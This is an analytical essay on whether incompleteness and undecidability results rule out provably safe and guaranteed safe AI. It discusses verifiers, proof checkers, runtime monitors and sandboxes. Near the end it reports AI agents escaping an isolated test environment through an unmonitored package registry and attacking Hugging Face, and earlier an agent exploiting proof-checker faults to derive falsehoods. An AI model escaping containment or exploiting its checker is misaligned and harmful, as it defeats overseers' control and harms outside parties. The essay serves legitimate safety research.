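# Incompleteness and undecidability objections to provably safe and guaranteed safe AI

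## The two proposals and the theorems raised against them

Provably safe systems and guaranteed safe AI (GS AI) are two related proposals for using mathematical proof to make powerful AI systems safe, which developers have mostly tried to do by testing. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that powerful hardware should run only software that carries a checked proof that it obeys rules people have agreed on. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose seventeen authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, proposes a wider family of approaches. Some critics argue that such proofs are logically impossible. Haider, writing on the containment of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI with the full range of human abilities), holds that Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem "collectively prove the impossibility of AI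 containment". Others, chiefly Andrew Dickson, object on practical grounds. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by one of the GS AI authors, calls Dickson's essay one of the two most substantive critiques.

### Proof-carrying code and the hardware that checks it

Tegmark and Omohundro's design starts from proof-carrying code, an idea in George Necula's 1998 thesis. Such code comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy certain specifications. Early uses covered modest properties such as type safety (roughly, that a program never treats one kind of data as another). Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the idea to AGI and to back it with what they call provably compliant hardware. Such hardware operates under a "provable contract", a secure mechanism that checks compliance with a formal specification before any action takes place. A graphics processor built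 this way would run only proof-carrying code, and a DNA synthesiser would make nothing without a proof of safety. Meta-contracts set the rules for creating or amending contracts, for instance by requiring a set voting procedure.

They illustrate the scheme with a terrorist group that wants to use an AGI to design a virus, a hired laboratory to make it and drones to spread it. The group would face a check at every stage: in the design software, the data centre, the synthesis machine and the drones' controls.

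Producing the code takes four steps: discovering the algorithms, writing the specification, generating code to meet it, and proving that the code meets it. People keep control of the specification, with AI helping them to leave nothing out, and AI does most of the rest. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed program will usually not be a neural network, because they consider the insides of language models far too messy to verify. Instead, a network would learn the skill, and then either that network or a second AI would rewrite it as ordinary code, using mechanistic interpretability (the study of what a network's internal parts compute).

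An AI may write the code and the proof, but nobody has to trust it, because people write the proof checker, which rejects false proofs. The subtitle of the 2023 paper calls this approach the only path to controllable AGI, though the body is more cautious in places, saying that it is "likely" the only way to avoid existential risk and "may" be the only guaranteed solution. The paper argues that testing can reveal flaws but never show that none remain, that a capable adversary will find any remaining flaw, and that, by an argument from Gödel's completeness theorem, a safety property without a proof must be open to violation.

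### Finding a proof and checking one

The division of labour between AI and checker rests on an asymmetry that no critic disputes. A formal proof is a finite string of symbols in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A proof checker tests each line in turn, a process that requires no insight and always finishes. Suber, in *Gödel's Proof*, warns students not to confuse this test of whether something is a proof with a test of whether a statement is a theorem, which reasonably strong systems usually lack.

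Finding the proof requires a search, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with length. Tegmark and Omohundro point to Metamath, a library of formal mathematics whose checker takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the proof's length. They also explain that splitting a proof at a good halfway statement can make the search feasible. For a proof of length $2n$, the split reduces the number of candidates from $2^{2n}$ to $2^n + 2^n$. When $n = 20$, that is a reduction from about a trillion to about two million, provided that someone or something guesses the right halfway statement.

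In 2023 the best evidence that AI could do such guessing was a Meta system that had proved 82.6% of Metamath's theorems. The evidence is much stronger now. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, describe OpenAI's release in October 2026 of more than seven hundred AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many of them with versions for the proof checker Lean. Proofs about large pieces of software are different, but they are checked in the same way. Kang and Kim also record that Lean's developers had to repair several faults during 2026 in its kernel, which checks the proofs. An OpenAI agent had used one of these faults to derive a falsehood in two separate ways. The checker needs less computation than any other part of the scheme, but people can still make mistakes in building it.

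### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues define a GS AI system by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. One example is a service that screens DNA orders. Its world model relates molecular structures to disease, its specification requires rejecting any sequence that could help make a pathogen, and an AI agent has to verify for each sequence that the risk stays below a conservative bound.

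In the formal version, $\pi$ is the system's policy, the rule that turns everything it has observed and done so far into a probability distribution over next actions. The specification $\psi$ assigns a number $\psi(\pi, m)$ between 0 and 1 to the policy and a world model $m$. The verifier computes or estimates this number, and the system qualifies if the number falls within a permissible set.

The guarantee can take three forms:

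- a formal proof that the system will always keep to the specification, for all inputs, relative to the world model;
- a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, which means that the true probability (again relative to the model) is no higher than the stated one;
- an estimate of such an upper bound that converges as the verifier gets more computing time.

The estimate is by far the weakest of these, because it may be lower than the true risk until it converges. Dalrymple and colleagues seem aware of this. They rank verifiers on a scale from 0, no quantitative guarantee, to 10, a proof short enough for people to read. Methods that converge only in the limit are at levels 6 and 7, while "strong guarantees" need level 8 or above, where the verifier at least outputs, after a finite time, how much it has left uncovered. Their definition therefore includes systems that don't meet their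 own standard for a strong guarantee.

GS AI therefore demands less than the 2023 proposal and covers more systems. Tegmark and Omohundro list proofs of probability bounds as a research problem, but they mainly envisage code with a proof of compliance. Dalrymple and colleagues allow the AI to be built by any method, and it may remain an uninterpretable neural network if the verifier can certify it. The verifier may even certify individual outputs. An operator can also deploy a system for a fixed period, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This requires proving much less than good behaviour for ever. Dalrymple and colleagues treat the 2023 proposal as one member of the GS AI family, and concede that GS AI "may not be the only route" to quantitative guarantees.

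Dalrymple and colleagues do not mention undecidability, Turing, Rice or Gödel in their section on the verifier. The difficulty they discuss there is that verifying even simple properties of software currently takes a great deal of highly specialised labour, which they hope to hand over to AI systems trained only on mathematics and computer science. They come closest to the logical objection in a footnote to the formal definition, which permits a verifier that never terminates and instead produces better and better estimates. This leaves room for questions that no terminating procedure can settle, though they do not present it as an answer to Turing.

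### Five theorems

The halting problem concerns Turing machines, idealised computers with a finite list of rules and an unlimited tape for memory. Yanofsky (2017) explains in *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* that such a machine either reaches a point where no rule applies, and halts, or runs for ever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved, in a slightly different but equivalent form, that no single algorithm can tell for every machine which of the two will happen. It is still possible to tell for some individual programs. For example, a program that tries 1, 3, 5 and so on, and halts only when it finds a number divisible by two, will run for ever, and a line of arithmetic shows why.

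Rice's theorem extends the result to nearly any question about what a program computes. If a property concerns only the function from inputs to outputs, and some programs have it while others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. One such property is answering 0 to every input. The theorem doesn't cover whether a program is under a hundred lines long, which concerns its text, or whether it stops within a thousand steps on input 0, which anyone can settle by running it. Kang and Kim point out that escape from a sandbox (a sealed test environment) is a property of the run and not of the function computed, so they derive its undecidability from the halting problem without using Rice's theorem.

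Gödel's incompleteness theorems, published in 1931, are about formal systems, in which a machine can check whether a statement is an axiom and whether an inference is valid. The first theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, covers every consistent system "within which a certain amount of elementary arithmetic can be carried out". Every such system has a statement in its own language that it can neither prove nor refute. A few axioms for addition and multiplication are enough for the theorem to apply. It doesn't apply to Presburger arithmetic, which has only addition and can prove or refute every statement in its language.

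For example, Gödel's method can be applied to Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. It builds a sentence about numbers that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in Peano arithmetic". If the axioms are consistent, they neither prove nor refute it. Another system can prove it, such as one that adds the sentence as an axiom, but that larger system will have an unsettled sentence of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theorem is often misread as showing that some truths are unprovable in an absolute sense.

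The second incompleteness theorem needs slightly more arithmetic. A consistent system with that much arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Peano arithmetic, for example, cannot prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. ZFC, the set theory in which mathematicians can carry out nearly all their ordinary work, can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent but cannot prove its own consistency.

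Gödel's completeness theorem predates his incompleteness theorems and guarantees that certain proofs exist. It was the main result of his 1929 dissertation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*, and it concerns first-order logic, in which "all" and "some" range over individual objects and not over sets of them. If a statement is true in every model of some first-order axioms, meaning every structure in which the axioms hold, then it can be proved from those axioms. For instance, the axioms for a group hold both for adding integers and for rotating a cube. Every group has exactly one element that leaves the others unchanged, so this can be proved from the axioms. The order of operations doesn't matter when adding integers but does when rotating a cube, so the axioms neither prove nor refute that order is irrelevant. The theorem is compatible with incompleteness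 because Gödel's sentence is true of the ordinary whole numbers but false in some nonstandard model of the same axioms, so completeness doesn't guarantee a proof of it.

"Complete" therefore has several meanings. First-order logic is complete because every consequence of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Peano arithmetic is an incomplete theory because it can neither prove nor disprove some statements. A complete verifier is one that accepts every safe system. A verifier that rejects every system is sound, because it never accepts an unsafe one, but it is as incomplete as a verifier can be. "Undecidable" has two meanings. Logicians apply it to a single sentence that a theory can neither prove nor disprove, and also to a question with infinitely many cases, such as halting, that no single algorithm answers correctly in every case.

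### The objection in its two usual forms

Critics most often claim that no algorithm can decide whether an AI system is safe. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can determine, for an arbitrary AI model, whether its outputs satisfy a non-trivial alignment requirement. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, concludes the same for Turing-complete architectures, which can carry out any computation, but finds that for simple feedforward networks the problem is decidable and NP-hard, with no known efficient method. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, argue that no algorithm can predict whether a language model coupled to a general-purpose computer will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. If memory and running time are limited, the question becomes decidable but remains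 intractable.

These critics use similar theorems but draw more varied conclusions. The title of *Pandora's Toolbox* rules out verification altogether. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) rules out only a universal procedure that is at once infallible, complete and tractable. Melo and colleagues end up close to Tegmark and Omohundro. They argue that since nobody can test arbitrary models for alignment, developers should build systems from operations already proved to be aligned.

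The other form of the objection is that some safe systems cannot be proved safe, even with a better search for proofs. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) measures the complexity of a string by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Its result is that no finite formal verifier can certify every policy-compliant instance of behaviour once the instances become complex enough, however much computing power is available. Each instance is a single input-output pair, not a whole AI system. Kang and Kim make the corresponding point about whole programs, which is that for any fixed theory of the usual kind, some safe programs cannot be proved safe within that theory.

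## Undecidability: what Turing's and Rice's theorems rule out

### The halting reduction

The proof that no algorithm can decide safety for every program takes only a few lines. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply it to AI as follows. Suppose someone had a perfect safety checker, an algorithm that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running the program on that input will harm people. Now take any Turing machine T and any input I, and write a new program that does two things:

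1. It simulates T on I.
2. If the simulation ends, it carries out some fixed harmful act.

The simulation happens inside the computer and harms nobody, so the new program does harm if and only if T halts on I. The checker's output would therefore show whether T halts, which would solve the halting problem for every machine. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this, so no such checker exists.

According to Kang and Kim, the argument requires that some program can break the rule, and that running a simulation first neither breaks the rule nor prevents a program from breaking it afterward. Most rules that people would care about meet both conditions.

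Melo and colleagues give a more direct version. They imagine a program that contains the verifier's code and a copy of its own. The program runs the verifier on itself, then produces a forbidden output if it passes and behaves safely if it fails. A sound verifier never passes an unsafe program, so it has to fail this one, which means it rejects a program that behaves safely. Improving the verifier doesn't help, because someone can build the same kind of program around the improved version.

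### Who uses the argument, and against what

Alfonseca and colleagues wrote before either proposal existed. They considered containment, in which a control program lets a superintelligence act only when the act will harm nobody. To apply a result about every program to a superintelligence, they assume that such a system must be able to run any program, on an input as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that total containment is "in principle, impossible". In the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, their co-author Iyad Rahwan says the containment algorithm would be unusable because people would not know whether it was still analysing the threat or had already stopped the AI. A deadline removes that particular difficulty. If the checker hasn't approved a program in time, the operator treats it as refused, though this means some safe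 programs never run.

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, address security in general. They list Rice's theorem, unverifiability and uncontainability among the limits on deduction, and conclude that such limits "deny 100%-guarantees for security". They acknowledge weaknesses in some of the results they survey. Their table describes the proof of Yampolskiy's own claim that AI is uncontrollable as less than rigorous and as holding "under degenerate conditions".

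More recent work concerns whether alignment can be verified. Agarwal argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable all at once. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita adds arguments about finite machines and about systems that rewrite themselves. Neither cites the 2023 proposal or GS AI, although Gumbau Mezquita discusses proof-carrying code. Two other works each cite one of the proposals and are more favorable to it. Melo and colleagues cite Tegmark and Omohundro and say that undecidability reinforces their case. Kang and Kim say that only a proof can establish safety, and they cite Dalrymple and colleagues as taking that route.

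### From every program to one program

The theorem rules out a single algorithm that sorts every program correctly, but it doesn't imply that a developer's particular program can't be proved safe. Alfonseca and colleagues accept this in their glossary, where they explain that some programs are predictable despite the halting problem. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge makes the same point by analogy in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021): no procedure settles every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Omohundro answers the halting-problem objection by arguing that nobody needs to verify software in general, because developers can design their systems to be verifiable.

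Here is a program small enough to verify completely. A variable $x$ starts at 0. Each step replaces $x$ with $(x + 2) \bmod 10$, the remainder when $x + 2$ is divided by 10. The specification forbids $x = 7$. The program never stops, so nobody can test it by waiting for it to finish. The proof uses the invariant "$x$ is even and below 10":

- The invariant holds at the start, since 0 is even and below 10.
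- Every step preserves it. Adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, and the remainder on dividing an even number by 10 is even and below 10.
- It excludes a violation, since 7 is odd.

So $x$ never equals 7, however long the program runs. Listing the values would also show this, since they go 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and back to 0. If 10 were replaced with $10^{100}$, no computer could finish the list, but the proof would still be three lines long. If the program didn't take the remainder at all, $x$ would grow forever, but it would still always be even and so never equal 7. Writing the program in a Turing-complete language would not make the proof any harder. Kang and Kim describe the invariant as the usual form of a safety proof, and they cite a verified operating-system kernel and a verified compiler as large examples.

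Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this kind of reply. They say that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those used in train scheduling, and cannot help with a superintelligence that can run any program, because verifying it would mean verifying every program. I find this step much weaker than their theorem, because they also assume that the system's language includes an explicit operation that harms people. A system that runs whatever program it receives, with that operation available, will run the one-line program that performs it. Such a system is plainly unsafe, and a verifier can reject it without solving the halting problem. The harder cases are systems with a barrier between arbitrary computation and the harmful act, where the question is whether the barrier in that particular design works.

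CSER would instead engineer the AI not to run arbitrary subroutines. This restriction is severe because AI agents now routinely write and run their own code. A good barrier would make the restriction unnecessary. CSER also concedes that complex programs may remain unpredictable in practice and that this is potentially a great source of risk.

Melo and colleagues give a procedure for designing systems that can be verified. The developer starts with a finite set of models and operations, with proofs that the models have the desired property and that the operations preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be built from these in finitely many steps, and all of them have the property. Their main example is halting. Each layer of a neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so any finite stack of layers halts. If a developer puts a language model inside an agent's loop, halting is no longer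 guaranteed unless a counter forces the loop to end.

Halting is a convenient example because finite running times add up to a finite total. Many other properties are harder to preserve when components are combined. For instance, two components might each reveal a harmless half of a password and together reveal all of it. Proving that the operations preserve such a property may be most of the work, but neither Turing's theorem nor Rice's rules out such a proof.

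### Limits on testing

Some recent results concern testing, although their conclusions are about certification in general. One of Agarwal's two arguments is that a fast verifier can query only finitely many inputs, and two systems may agree on all of those but differ elsewhere. The example is a family of classifiers that answer 1 whenever the input exceeds a threshold $\theta$ and count as aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give identical answers unless a query falls between them. This is a problem for a verifier that sees only the answers, but one that reads the program can compare $\theta$ with 0.05 directly.

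The same limitation applies to Gumbau Mezquita's theorem that every honest bounded verifier can be evaded. Its verifiers judge a system by its behaviour on a finite set of inputs, so a system can behave well on those inputs and badly on others. The proof about $x$, by contrast, covers infinitely many steps without observing any of them.

Agarwal's other argument, from Rice's theorem and NP-hardness, does apply to verifiers that read the program, and it is enough to establish the trilemma. Agarwal notes that language models with fixed context windows and finite precision are not strictly Turing-complete, so only the NP-hardness part applies to them. NP-hardness is about the worst case, which a developer can try to avoid when choosing the design.

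### Self-modifying systems

Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite themselves. Under fairly mild conditions, no algorithm can tell for every system whether its next modification will preserve its safety status. Gumbau Mezquita infers from this that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate.

The theorem is right, but the inference fails, as a variant of the earlier example shows. Suppose a program answers every input with the same number, and each modification raises that number by 2. The program is safe if it always answers and never answers 7. A system that starts at 5 becomes unsafe at its first modification, so this way of modifying programs can destroy safety, as the theorem requires. A system that starts at 0 never stops changing, but its answer is always even, so it never answers 7. A more realistic system could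 maintain a comparable invariant by installing only successors that carry a checked proof of safety.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, which then needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. This may be true of a supervisor that has to work out the AI's behaviour for itself, but a proof checker only has to check a proof that someone else supplies.

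### Finite machines and Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Turing's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. A machine with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states, so in principle someone could check every state it can reach. Kang and Kim grant this but point out that real machines have billions of bits, which makes the check infeasible. Melo and colleagues similarly argue that verifying one computer would take a much larger one. Both objections concern checking states one by one, which an invariant makes unnecessary. For example, chess has about $10^{44}$ positions by Gumbau Mezquita's figure, too many to examine, but it is easy to prove that a bishop never leaves squares of its own colour.

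Gumbau Mezquita tries to extend the undecidability objection to finite systems, using a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations among them, such as the states of a chip and the transitions between them. The proof is another reduction from the halting problem. For any Turing machine M, one can write a sentence describing a complete run of M on a finite grid of times and tape cells. Some finite structure fits this description if M halts, and none does if M runs for ever. The negation of the sentence is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when M never halts. An algorithm that listed all such truths would eventually confirm, for every machine that never halts, that it never halts, which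 no algorithm can do.

The difficulty comes from covering all finite structures at once, since there are infinitely many and their size has no limit. One can check a sentence in a single finite structure by going through its objects. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges this in a corollary, but argues that an AI that modifies itself could end up in any finite configuration, so the guarantee has to cover them all.

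This isn't so on fixed hardware. The program is stored in the machine's memory, so every version the machine could ever run is already included in its $2^n$ states. A system that can keep acquiring hardware does need a guarantee that holds for every size, but Trakhtenbrot's theorem only rules out a general method for proving such guarantees, and individual guarantees can still have proofs. For example, induction on the length of a queue proves that every finite queue with someone in it has a last person.

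### What every sound verifier must refuse

Any sound verifier rejects infinitely many safe programs. If it rejected only finitely many, we could list them in a table and accept any program that is in the table or that the verifier accepts. This combined procedure would classify every program correctly, which the halting reduction rules out. Kang and Kim use the same finite-table argument to show that any search for exploits that stops at a computable point will miss infinitely many unsafe programs.

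More time doesn't remove the limit. If a machine halts, its run is finite evidence that anyone can check, but no single kind of finite, checkable evidence exists for every machine that runs for ever.

A better AI proof-finder doesn't remove the limit either, a result Kang and Kim call "proposer independence". In their model, a proposer suggests candidates one at a time, a verifier tests each, and a stopping rule determines when to give up and answer "no". For proofs of safety, a candidate is a text that may be a proof. Every "yes" is correct, but if the underlying question is undecidable, infinitely many of the "no" answers are wrong. The argument assumes only that the proposer and the stopping rule are computable, so it applies both to a program that tries every string in order and to a model trained on every proof ever written.

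In practice, a better proposer finds more proofs within the same budget. OpenAI gave the model behind its October 2026 mathematical manuscripts roughly four thousand problems, and the manuscripts fall into 372 families. Searching through strings in order would have produced almost nothing comparable. But the model's failure to find a proof doesn't alone show that none exists. This is tolerable for a safety verifier, since the failure leads to a refusal rather than a false assurance.

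The word "infinitely" also gives little idea of how often a verifier would refuse a program that somebody wants to run, because every program has infinitely many variants that differ only in idle instructions. In a small practical example, Agarwal trained a network with 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region, then applied a fast, sound method that computes a guaranteed lower bound on the output. The method certified parts of the region covering up to 49% of it and was inconclusive from 64% upwards. For the whole square, the lower bound was only 0.0002. Some of those refusals may have been correct, since the network reached only 95% accuracy on a grid of test points. Any that were wrong came from the fast method's imprecision, because the property is decidable for such a small network.

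### What the refusals cost

When a verifier refuses a safe program, a developer may still be able to get the same behaviour from a version that is easy to prove safe. Suppose that the specification forbids certain actions and that a test can recognise each forbidden action before it takes effect. The developer can then put any program inside a wrapper that tests every action before releasing it and replaces forbidden actions with a harmless default. The wrapped program is safe whatever is inside, and the invariant that proves it is that no forbidden action has been released so far. If the inner program was already safe, the wrapper never blocks anything, and the behaviour is the same apart from a delay.

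This works even for the program in the halting reduction, which attempts the harmful act only if T halts. The wrapper blocks that attempt, so the wrapped program is safe whether or not T halts, and nobody has to determine whether it does.

Monitors of this kind, for which Kang and Kim cite Fred Schneider's 2000 paper on enforceable security policies, watch each step of a program and block the steps that a policy forbids. Melo and colleagues propose a similar filter, in which a judge function examines each output and replaces any it rejects. They require the inner model to halt, so that there is an output to judge. A pure prohibition doesn't need this requirement, because a model that never produces an output can't produce a forbidden one, although such a model is of little use. Such checks fit both Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, in which provable contracts check compliance before any action,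 and that of Dalrymple and colleagues, which allows a verifier to certify individual outputs.

The wrapper depends on several conditions, the most demanding of which is that the test must recognise a violation in time. This is easy for a rule that a motor may never exceed a certain speed, because the test only compares two numbers. But it is unclear whether anyone could write a test for a rule against publishing anything that would help someone make a weapon, which is a problem of specification. The halting problem also applies again if the proposed action is to run another program and the test has to predict everything that program will do. No test can do this in general, so the wrapper has to let the program run and check its actions one by one.

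Blocking an action must also be safe. Melo and colleagues assume that every input has at least one acceptable output to fall back on. This is reasonable for a chatbot, which can decline to answer, but less so for the controller of an aircraft in flight.

Finally, every route to the outside world must pass through the wrapper. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment, and roughly 700 then attacked the AI company Hugging Face. They got out through the package registry, which supplied software packages and was the only part of the environment that could reach the internet. Kang and Kim attribute the escape to the monitor not covering that route. They point out that a sandbox replaces a claim about the program inside it with a claim about the monitor. This usually helps, because people can design the monitor to be small and easy to verify, while the program could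 be anything. Someone still has to prove the claim about the monitor and make sure that the routes listed in the proof match those on the machine they are actually running.

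## Incompleteness: what a proof system can and cannot prove about a safe machine

### A safe program with no safety proof

For any consistent theory T of the usual kind, such as ZFC, Gödel's second theorem gives a specific safe program that T cannot prove safe. The program checks each finite text, in order of length, to see whether it is a proof of 0 = 1 in T. If it finds one, it does something forbidden. Otherwise it moves on to the next text.

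Since T is consistent, the program never finds a proof and never misbehaves. But if T could prove that the program is safe, it could also prove its own consistency, which the second theorem rules out. A stronger theory, with the consistency of T as an extra axiom, proves the program safe in a few lines.

The example is contrived. Nobody has a use for this program, and deleting the forbidden act would leave one that behaves identically and is trivially safe. Anyone who relies on T for safety proofs already assumes that T doesn't prove falsehoods, and so has good reason to believe the program is safe, but a verifier working in T still has to reject it.

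Such programs can be quite small. In *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, Yedidia and Aaronson (2016) gave the first explicit Turing machine that never halts although ZFC cannot prove it. The machine has 7,910 states. According to bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers*, they expected a search through ZFC's theorems to need very many states, so they used a statement about graphs by Harvey Friedman instead. Later machines search directly for a proof of 0 = 1 and are far smaller. The smallest listed in BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* has 215 states. Vladimir Reshetnikov found it on 21 October 2026, when the record ten days earlier had been 335, and formalised the result with the AI model Claude. Strictly, this machine searches for a contradiction in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, but that axiom never helps to prove that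 a machine runs for ever.

The true minimum is at least six states, because researchers have settled the behaviour of every machine with five or fewer. Aaronson has conjectured that 20 are enough. If so, ZFC cannot settle the behaviour of some very short programs, though people designed all the record-holders listed to have this property.

### The argument from completeness

Tegmark and Omohundro use a different theorem of Gödel's, the completeness theorem, to argue that a system without a safety proof is unsafe. They write that, by this theorem, any statement that is true in all models has a proof, and that even the largest computers have finitely many states. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AGI may well find. Omohundro repeated the argument in 2024 when replying to Dickson's essay.

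The completeness theorem alone doesn't support this conclusion. If a property has no proof from some axioms, it fails in some model of those axioms, but that model need not describe the actual machine. For example, T cannot prove that the program searching for a proof of 0 = 1 is safe, so T has a model in which the program misbehaves. This nonstandard model contains extra "numbers" larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the misbehaviour happens at a step numbered by one of these extra elements. A real computer never reaches such a step, however long it runs, so an attacker cannot exploit the misbehaviour.

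The argument can be repaired for a single, fully described machine with finitely many states. Its reachable states can be listed by starting with the initial state and repeatedly adding every state that some input can lead to, until no new states appear. If the list contains no forbidden state, then "the machine is in a listed state" is an invariant that proves safety. Checking the list is a finite computation, and even weak systems of arithmetic can prove the results of finite computations. One use of induction extends the conclusion to all later steps. If the list contains a forbidden state, some sequence of inputs leads there, so the machine is unsafe. Tegmark and Omohundro are therefore right that safety without a proof is impossible for such a machine, but the argument depends almost entirely on the machine being finite, which they mention only in passing.

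The repaired argument uses an invariant that lists the machine's states, and this list can be too long to write out. A machine with 300 bits of state can have about $2 \times 10^{90}$ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A shorter invariant may exist, but the argument does not guarantee one.

A safety property can be false without anyone being able to find a violation. Suppose a door opens for a secret 300-bit key, and the specification says that it must stay shut for anyone who wasn't given the key. A burglar could guess the key, so the property is false and has no proof. But the burglar would need about $10^{90}$ guesses on average. Tegmark and Omohundro want machines that nobody can log in to without valid credentials, but for a password-protected machine, the most anyone can prove is that a break-in is extremely improbable. GS AI allows for this by accepting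 bounds on probability.

### Continuous and unbounded models

The repair covers the computer, but most safety specifications also concern its surroundings, where positions and temperatures vary continuously. Engineers use hybrid systems to model a digital controller acting on such quantities. In a room with a thermostat, for example, the temperature changes smoothly while the heater switches on and off. The safety question is whether the system can ever reach a forbidden region.

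No algorithm answers this question for all hybrid systems. *What's Decidable About Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke et al., 1995) proved this even for some systems in which every quantity changes at a constant rate between switches. The problem arises because a single real number can store unlimited information. A reading of $1/2^n$ can represent a counter that stands at $n$, so halving the reading adds one to the counter and doubling it subtracts one. Two counters are enough to imitate any Turing machine, so such a system can imitate the 215-state machine and enter the forbidden region only if that machine halts. If ZFC is consistent, the system is safe but ZFC cannot prove it. Models with unlimited discrete memory raise the same problem.

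A physical device could not carry out this encoding for long. By the time the counter reaches 200, neighbouring readings differ by less than $10^{-60}$, so the slightest noise would destroy the information. *Delta-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) bases a method on this observation. The user chooses a small tolerance $\delta$, and the algorithm reports either that the model is safe or that it would become unsafe if its numerical conditions were relaxed by $\delta$. A report of "safe" is always correct for the model. The other report can be a false alarm only if the system's safety margin is below $\delta$, and few engineers would want to build such a system.

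The method needs limits on the running time, the number of switches and the range of every quantity, so it suits the GS AI option of deploying a system for a fixed period. For longer periods, an invariant may work. Omohundro's example is a weight on a frictionless spring, which obeys $m\,d^2x/dt^2 = -kx$. Its total energy, $E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$, never changes. This proves that the weight never moves further than $\sqrt{2E/k}$ from its resting point, which no simulation could establish for all time.

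Tegmark and Omohundro recognise that a proof about a physical device needs more than a proof about its software. One open problem they list is how to bound the error when a computation represents a physical system, and how to turn that bound into limits on behaviour.

### Short proofs and long ones

Even when a proof exists, its length can depend enormously on the proof system. Suppose a computer has $n$ locks, and only one process (a running program) can hold each lock at a time. Then $n + 1$ processes can't all hold a lock at once. This is obvious to a person, since there are more processes than locks.

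A verifier might use resolution, a proof system with a single rule. Its statements are lists of alternatives, such as "process 1 holds lock 1 or process 1 holds lock 2". From "A or B" and "A is false or C", the rule derives "B or C". To prove the fact about locks, the verifier assumes that every process holds a lock and that no two share one, then derives a contradiction. Armin Haken proved in *The Intractability of Resolution* (1985) that the length of the shortest such derivation grows exponentially with $n$.

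Stephen Cook showed in 1976 that a proof of polynomial length exists if the system also lets the prover introduce abbreviations for combinations of earlier statements. The proof removes one process and one lock at a time. If some other process holds the last lock, Cook's construction reassigns that process to the lock that the last process held. It then removes the last process and the last lock, which leaves $n$ processes sharing $n - 1$ locks without conflict. Repeating this eventually leaves two processes sharing one lock without conflict, which is impossible.

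Tegmark and Omohundro praise SAT solvers, programs that search for ways to satisfy logical conditions, as excellent on practical problems. But the main search method in modern solvers produces resolution proofs, so Haken's bound applies to it on the plain version of the lock problem. Such a solver's failure doesn't show that the system is unsafe or even that its safety is hard to prove. An AI that can invent useful abbreviations may find a short proof in a stronger proof system, and a simple checker can still test that proof.

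A more general argument that some checks must take exponential time relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the worst cases of 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying logical conditions, need exponential time. Engineers can translate the question of whether any input makes a circuit violate its specification within a fixed number of steps into 3-SAT. OpenAI released an AI-written refutation of the hypothesis in October 2026, and Anthropic posted its own as *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, so the argument no longer works. The running time may still be impractical, and nobody knows whether 3-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm, because P versus NP remains open. Haken's result still stands because it doesn't depend on the hypothesis. With no limit on the number of steps, verifying finite systems is PSPACE-hard, as Gumbau Mezquita notes, which makes it at least as hard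 as 3-SAT and probably harder.

### Trusting the proof system

A safety proof in T is worth having only if T can be trusted. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that every machine is safe. A consistent T can't prove its own consistency. Such a proof would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent theory would also prove itself consistent. Confidence in T has to come from elsewhere, such as long experience with its axioms or a consistency proof in another theory.

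John Harrison's *Towards Self-Verification of HOL Light* (2006) shows how far a proof assistant can go in verifying itself. HOL Light accepts a theorem only if it passes through a core of a few hundred lines of code. Harrison used HOL Light to prove that a version of this core without the axiom of infinity is consistent. To prove that the full core is consistent, Harrison had to add an axiom asserting that a very large set exists. Someone who doubts the original axioms has little reason to accept the stronger one, but the proof can still expose mistakes in the code.

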